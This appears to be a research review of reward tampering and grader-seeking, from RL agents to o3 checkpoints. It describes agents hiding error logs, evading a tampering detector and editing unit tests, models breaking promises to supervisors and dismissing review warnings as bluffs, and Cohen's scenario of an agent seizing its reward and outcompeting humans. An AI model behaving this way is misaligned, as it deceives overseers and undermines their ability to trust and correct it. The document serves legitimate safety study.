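Everitt and colleagues generalise this. If at most q states are faulty, an agent can learn every true reward as long as each one is observable from a state known to be sound, or from more than 2q states, in which case the agent can take a majority vote. If the agent maximises expected true reward, its regret per step then shrinks to zero. Stories about other situations, an expert's behaviour and occasional careful evaluations by a person can all supply information about the rewards of other states. The vote fails if the sources share a mistake, as they would if one biased person wrote all the evaluations.

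For agents without a second source, the same paper suggests choosing at random among the states that look good. If 100 states look good and two of them are faulty, such an agent ends up in a faulty one 2% of the time, whereas an agent that always chooses the state with the highest reading may choose a faulty one.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method based on the idea of feedback from elsewhere. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for the action's later consequences, so the agent can maximize the immediate score and ignore the future.

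At every step, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. At present it does each half the time. The average scores it sees are:

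| Method | Score for working | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Feedback on a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering raises both scores by 5 on average, because the agent is equally likely to be tampering whichever action it asks about. Working still scores 1 higher, as it should. Uesato and colleagues prove that the method learns as if nobody had tampered, as long as tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about.

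The generous evaluator meets this condition, but the constant evaluator doesn't. If tampering fixed the next score at 10, the averages in the second row would be 5.5 and 5. Working would still have the higher average, but by half as much. If one act of tampering fixed the display permanently, the agent could learn nothing more.

They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent that pushed a block changed its own feedback. The task was to gather small apples worth 1 each, then step on a sensor that unlocked a room with a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

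| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
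| Standard, with true rewards it cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

A policy-gradient method adjusts a neural network directly so that actions with good scores become more likely. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent moves them by accident.

Most of the reduction in tampering came from agents ignoring the future. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half.

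The detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these tests was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent doesn't take, which may be harder than judging what happened. Uesato and colleagues also doubt that their condition holds in many real settings. An action that raised only its own score, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good, would violate the condition.

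### Testing what the reward is

For every agent described so far, a designer defined the true reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to infer its true reward from the rewards it receives. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may suppose that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove this wrong.

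An agent could be set up with a screen that shows how well it is doing its job and a camera that passes the number on as its reward. One hypothesis is that the agent's goal is a high number on the screen, and the other is that its goal is a high number in the camera. The two numbers have always been equal, so all the agent's experience fits both hypotheses. The agent could test which is correct by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

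Suppose that doing the job earns 0.5 per step, that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p, and that it does no work while it holds up the card. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card gains 0.5 in this step and in every later one. If it is wrong, the agent loses 0.5 once. With n steps to go, the test is worthwhile when

p · 0.5n > (1 − p) · 0.5, or n > (1 − p)/p.

The test is worthwhile with ten steps left if p = 0.1, and with a thousand left if p = 0.001. The calculation is the same as in example A, but here the result is certain in advance. The learning program always receives the number the camera records, so the card will appear to work. An agent that experimented only to gain information then has a reason to control the report.

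To get from here to a danger for people, the argument needs six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of where its reward comes from, so it considers both hypotheses.
2. It understands what a test costs and what it could gain, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. The test is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
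5. With enough kinds of action available, some way of taking over the reward exists.
6. If people try to stop a sufficiently advanced agent, it is likely to win.

Once the agent controls the camera, the main threat to its reward is that somebody will take that control away. It can always reduce that risk further by using more resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers write that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

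### Where the argument could fail

The formula shows that only an overwhelming bias against the camera hypothesis would stop an agent with a long future from running the test. An agent that cares only about the present step, like the short-sighted agents of Uesato and colleagues, has n = 1 and runs the test only if it already thinks the camera hypothesis is more likely than not. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a remedy, along with imitating people, choosing at random among good options, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behaviour, and have concerns about all of them.

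An ARL agent, as defined, never runs the test because it knows that an unseen reward counts as much as a seen one, which amounts to setting p to zero. Nobody has shown how to give that knowledge to a system that learns its goal from the numbers it receives.

The fourth premise can fail when people are watching the agent. If they would switch it off as soon as they saw the card, the agent could lose all its later rewards by running the test, whichever hypothesis is true, so it would do better to keep working. This protects people only as long as they would notice the card. The fifth premise is false for simple systems with few possible actions, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, though internet access would give an agent many more actions.

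In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes an assumption behind all six, that training an agent with reward makes it want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. If the task is to get pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward and no pizza than pizza and no reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents. In a policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. The network may come to favour pizza, or habits that lead to pizza, without ever representing the reward. Training also won't strengthen a tendency to tamper with the reward if the network never does so during training.

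The standard agents in the apple experiment don't refute this, because they came across the blocks during training and the inflated scores reinforced what they had done. Stronger evidence against it would be an agent that had never tampered but did so at its first opportunity, because it had worked out that tampering would raise its reward.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes his dispute with the writer Gwern, who maintains that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones do. The clearest cases are programs that plan, such as BAMCP++, which compares possible futures by their expected total reward and so has reward as its target by construction. An agent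 that works out the value of a query has to do something similar, so Turner's objection is weakest for the agents that handle paid feedback best.

Whether an agent keeps learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal* observes that after deployment, a system with a training cut-off only acts, while one that keeps learning is also shaped by feedback as it acts. If a system that is still learning happens to find a way to inflate its reward, the next update will strengthen whatever led it to do so, even if it had no such aim before.

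### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An agent can also receive inflated scores without altering the evaluator or the channel if the evaluator doesn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare two examples of behaviour and a program infers a reward function from their choices.

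In their model, the agent produces a sequence of states s, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o) about what probably happened and judges the behaviour by its expected return:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over every possible sequence s,

where G is the true return. A standard program assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore learns G_obs in place of G and trains the agent to do what looks best.

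Lang and colleagues describe two faults that a policy can have when compared with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the agent's return by more on average, which makes the agent look better. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the return by less, but the agent gives up some true return to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to describe last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults if each sequence of states always produces the same observation, and if that policy has a lower true return than the best policy, which in turn looks worse to the evaluator.

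In one example, an agent has to install the software package NumPy. By default, the log shows only errors, so it is empty both when the installation succeeds and when the agent doesn't try. The agent can turn on a long log that proves success but is a nuisance to read. Each attempt succeeds half the time. The reported errors imply that success is worth 5 more than not trying.

| Evaluator's belief that an empty log means success | Value of an empty log to the evaluator | What the agent learns to do |
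|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | Skip the installation |
| 10% | 0.5 | Install with the long log |

In both cases, the best policy is to install with the default log. The trusting evaluator gives the agent 4.5 for doing nothing, while the sceptical one leads it to produce a log that nobody wants.

The evaluator's guess about an empty log has the same effect as the constant that a programmer puts in place of ⊥. If it is too high, the agent prefers to leave a blank, and if it is too low, the agent pays too much to be seen. (The two labels overlap more than their names suggest. By the formal definitions, skipping the installation counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, although the agent justifies nothing.)

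In a second example, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. The evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The figures imply that a hidden failure is 6 worse than no attempt, so the evaluator values an empty log at −3 and overestimates each hidden failure by 3. Half the attempts fail, so the average overestimate is 1.5. The agent learned to hide the errors. When the evaluator was instead 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, the agent stopped hiding them. But when only one attempt in ten could succeed, the agent still tried and left the errors visible. Not trying was the better choice, but the evaluator would probably have taken the empty log for a hidden failure.

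All of this comes from small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which similar deception emerged in language models whose evaluators had limited time or information.

They also tried giving the learning program the evaluator's exact beliefs, so that it could infer G from G_obs. The agent then found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the case where errors were hidden half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the program can learn only the average value of the two from the evaluator's choices. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing the messages fits those choices as well as the true one does. No amount of further data of the same kind would help, as with the mirror-image worlds.

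Someone would also have to know those beliefs, which differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues mention one alternative, combining judgments based on the log, which take little effort, with a few more laborious ones based on everything that happened. The designers would then have to decide, much as an ARL agent does, which cases justify the effort of a full review.

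## How trained language models treat information about their grading

Language models learn in much the same way as the agent in the NumPy example. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model or a set of tests that run the model's code. The model rarely sees the score and usually has no way to request it.

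The algorithm therefore usually decides when to request feedback. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm that picks one of K language models for each prompt and can get feedback on only a fraction b of its rounds. It collects feedback whenever the whole-number part of b·t increases, where t is the round number. For b = 0.1, this happens every tenth round. It can request feedback on any past round it hasn't checked yet, and it picks the one that would be most informative. The language models are the arms of this bandit problem and make no decisions about feedback.

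### Which conclusions carry over

The results about how often to query apply to whoever pays for the feedback. A company could use them to decide how many answers to grade, but they don't predict what a language model will do.

An ARL agent learns nothing from an unseen reward (⊥), but training on a score changes a language model's weights even if the model never sees the score. If a model happens to read a grading script and then scores well, training can make it more likely to read such scripts, even if, as Turner argues, reward never becomes its goal.

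The conclusions that carry over apply to any system that pursues a score and can act to learn about it. Many language models now work as agents that open files, run programs and submit trial answers. If such a model pursues its score, it benefits from free information about the grader whenever that information could change its answer. It may also benefit from altering the grader, which is a separate incentive, as it was for the simpler agents.

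An ARL query reveals the reward for one action, whereas a grading script shows the model how the grader would score any answer. The script is closer to perfect information, and reading it may take only a little time.

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only written feedback. It can learn which action is best if the feedback depends on the reward in a way the agent understands.

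### What models have had to pay for

No published experiment seems to make a language model give something up to see its true score. Two designs from 2026 each include part of such an experiment.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a language model loses some of its final reward for each observation it makes before committing to an answer. The observations give it information about the task, much as a laboratory test gives a doctor information about a patient.

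*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) uses a judge to score an agent's search results and penalizes spending on the agent's calls to language models. In one run, average spending up to $0.355 per query carried no penalty, and each further $0.0355 cancelled out one fully correct answer. Afterwards, the system showed the judge's verdicts and the exact calculation of the score. It recorded the judge's cost but never deducted it, so there was no reason to avoid seeing this feedback.

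Combining the two would mean reducing the model's reward when it chooses to see the judge's verdict. The deduction would have to apply to the reward that the training algorithm receives, since a deduction stated only in the prompt has no effect on training. The algorithm could still record the scores the model declined to see, and so train the model on its true return.

### Looking for the grader

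Experimenters have more often left information about the grader where a model could find it without giving anything up. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training.

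In five tests where the model could run commands, an early and a late checkpoint each searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of their 507 runs, the late one more often. This count also includes runs in which the model came across a grading file while exploring and then read it, so it doesn't by itself show an intention to cheat. In one hand-picked case, a model added an unrelated piece of code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it.

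*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested how far the model would go to use such information. The prompt contained an instruction about which number to output and a hint that an odd number would earn the reward instead. The late checkpoint followed the hint more consistently than the early one or the released version of o3. Even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

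That is the closest any of these models came to giving something up for information about its reward. But the effort didn't lower its score, so the result doesn't show how much reward the model would have given up for the hint.

Warnings reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when told that the developers didn't want this, or that people would review its reasoning in every such case. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the warning was a bluff.

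Newer models have also tried to find out how an evaluation works. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

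### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Seeing that a model has opened a grading script doesn't show what it would have done if the script had rewarded something else. Højmark and colleagues tried to find out by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

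Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise, or break it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, from about 300 runs each:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

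The last column applies the measure that Højmark and colleagues use for most of their results:

Δ = logit R(grader favours f, rival favours the opposite) − logit R(grader favours the opposite, rival favours f).

R is how often the model shows behaviour f, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 4.2 means the change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, whereas at the early checkpoint it only doubled them.

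The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Documents describing the opposite kind of grader stopped most of the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

These documents need a rival to the grader. In earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, the model often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please the user.

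Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and ran them on 14 coding tests. Later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, company leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so the shift is less likely to come only from later checkpoints being better at learning from documents.

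The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed. All of these results come from a single training run. The method took many attempts to get working, so if a new model showed no effect, the reason might be a problem with the documents.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is much simpler, but it gave unstable results. In one arrangement, gpt-5.5 favoured the grader over its two rivals by 19 and 40 percentage points. With one line added to the prompt, those margins were −9 and −5. In some of its reasoning, the model described the conflict as a test of whether it would choose the grader, and then chose the other side.

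### Models trained to exploit their reward

If pursuing a score makes a model sensitive to its grader, training it to cheat for a score should increase that sensitivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests as the grader, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues put these models and their unmodified originals through the coding-style comparison. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference, for one of the style choices, rose as follows:

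| Model | Original | After learning to exploit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that specific behavior. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which apply less directly to another company's model. On the test with the promise, Kimi K2.5's shift was smaller or negative.

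*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) removes the separate grader. The model writes an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1 for its own work, and g is its reward. Giving itself a 1 always earns more than an honest lower grade, however bad the answer is, and the experiments found grade inflation. Grade inflation alone doesn't show that the model pursues reward, because the training algorithm strengthens high grades whatever the model is aiming at. It might still suggest this, as a preference for the constant evaluator might.

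### Thinking about graders without being asked

Developers also look for signs of this in the reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same stage of o3's training for reasoning about scoring or supervision outside the story the model was given. Such reasoning increased in tests of both ability and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), even on a test where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

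One comparison resembles a test of the value of information. In the first version, a model answering questions learns that the developers won't deploy it if it scores above a threshold. In the second, they won't deploy it if it scores below the threshold. During training, the model's reasoning about being in an evaluation increased in the first version but not in the second. In the second version, a model with the goal of being deployed should do its best, so thinking about the evaluation can't change its answers.

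Safety training had uneven effects. On a test where the model could falsify records, reasoning about scoring or supervision fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons. On an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In ordinary use, it appeared in about 0.03% of the replies sampled from ChatGPT.

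Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that this awareness grows during training and is lower in deployment. When researchers suppressed this awareness inside the model, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

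*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that reading a model's reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It also points out that most of the automated evaluators belong to the same family as the model they judge, so they may share its assumptions. Monitoring the model's internal activity addresses the first problem, though the activity it detects still has to be interpreted correctly.

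### Reward, success or habit

A model that reads a grading script may be pursuing reward. It may also be trying to do the task well, as a programmer reads tests to find out what a program has to do. Or it may read the script out of habit, because looking at tests often preceded a high score in training.

The broken promises are the best evidence for the first explanation. A model that aimed only to finish the task, or that had a fixed habit of finishing tasks, would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the company's leadership, as described in its documents, preferred completion.

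That doesn't rule out a more flexible habit of doing whatever graders seem to like. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one writer argues that Claude Opus behaves as if obeying an "overpowering urge", because it is nearly impossible to get it to act like a model with a goal such as satisfying the user. Another replies by citing results from Højmark and colleagues, which show that beliefs about the grader affect o3's behaviour, but not whether o3 would still follow the grader if doing so no longer earned it anything.

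If a model pursues reward, the reward may be its final goal or a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. One commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* thinks o3 follows the hint for the immediate reward, because a model with long-term plans would hide such behaviour. Another replies that training had not yet penalised the behaviour, so the model had no reason to hide it.

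A model's written reasoning can help explain its behaviour only if researchers distinguish mentioning the grader from being motivated by it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests models that were rewarded for misbehaviour by giving them requests from users who claim to be graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the claim, whether it gives the claim as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

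The test with a known reward could separate the explanations by behaviour. Suppose a model has finished its answer and knows that its score is already fixed at either 1 or 0. It can pay 0.2 to see the score report, which contains nothing else. A second test gives it a task where the grader and the user want different things:

| What drives the model | Score known to be 1 | Score known to be 0 | Grader and user disagree |
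|---|---|---|---|
| Its total score, seen or unseen | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Follows the grader |
| Only the scores it sees | Pays | Doesn't pay | Follows the grader |
| Success at the user's task | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Follows the user |
| A habit of checking | Pays | Pays | Does what training usually rewarded |

A model that pursues reward as a means to something else would behave like one of the first two, so this wouldn't settle the commenters' dispute.

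The model would also have to believe that the score was fixed and that the fee was real. A model that treats a warning about human review as a bluff might doubt both claims, and one that recognises the setup as a test might decline the report because it expects a grader to approve of declining. Researchers could try to instil the two beliefs with invented documents, a method Højmark and colleagues used, and check that the model acts on them before offering the report.
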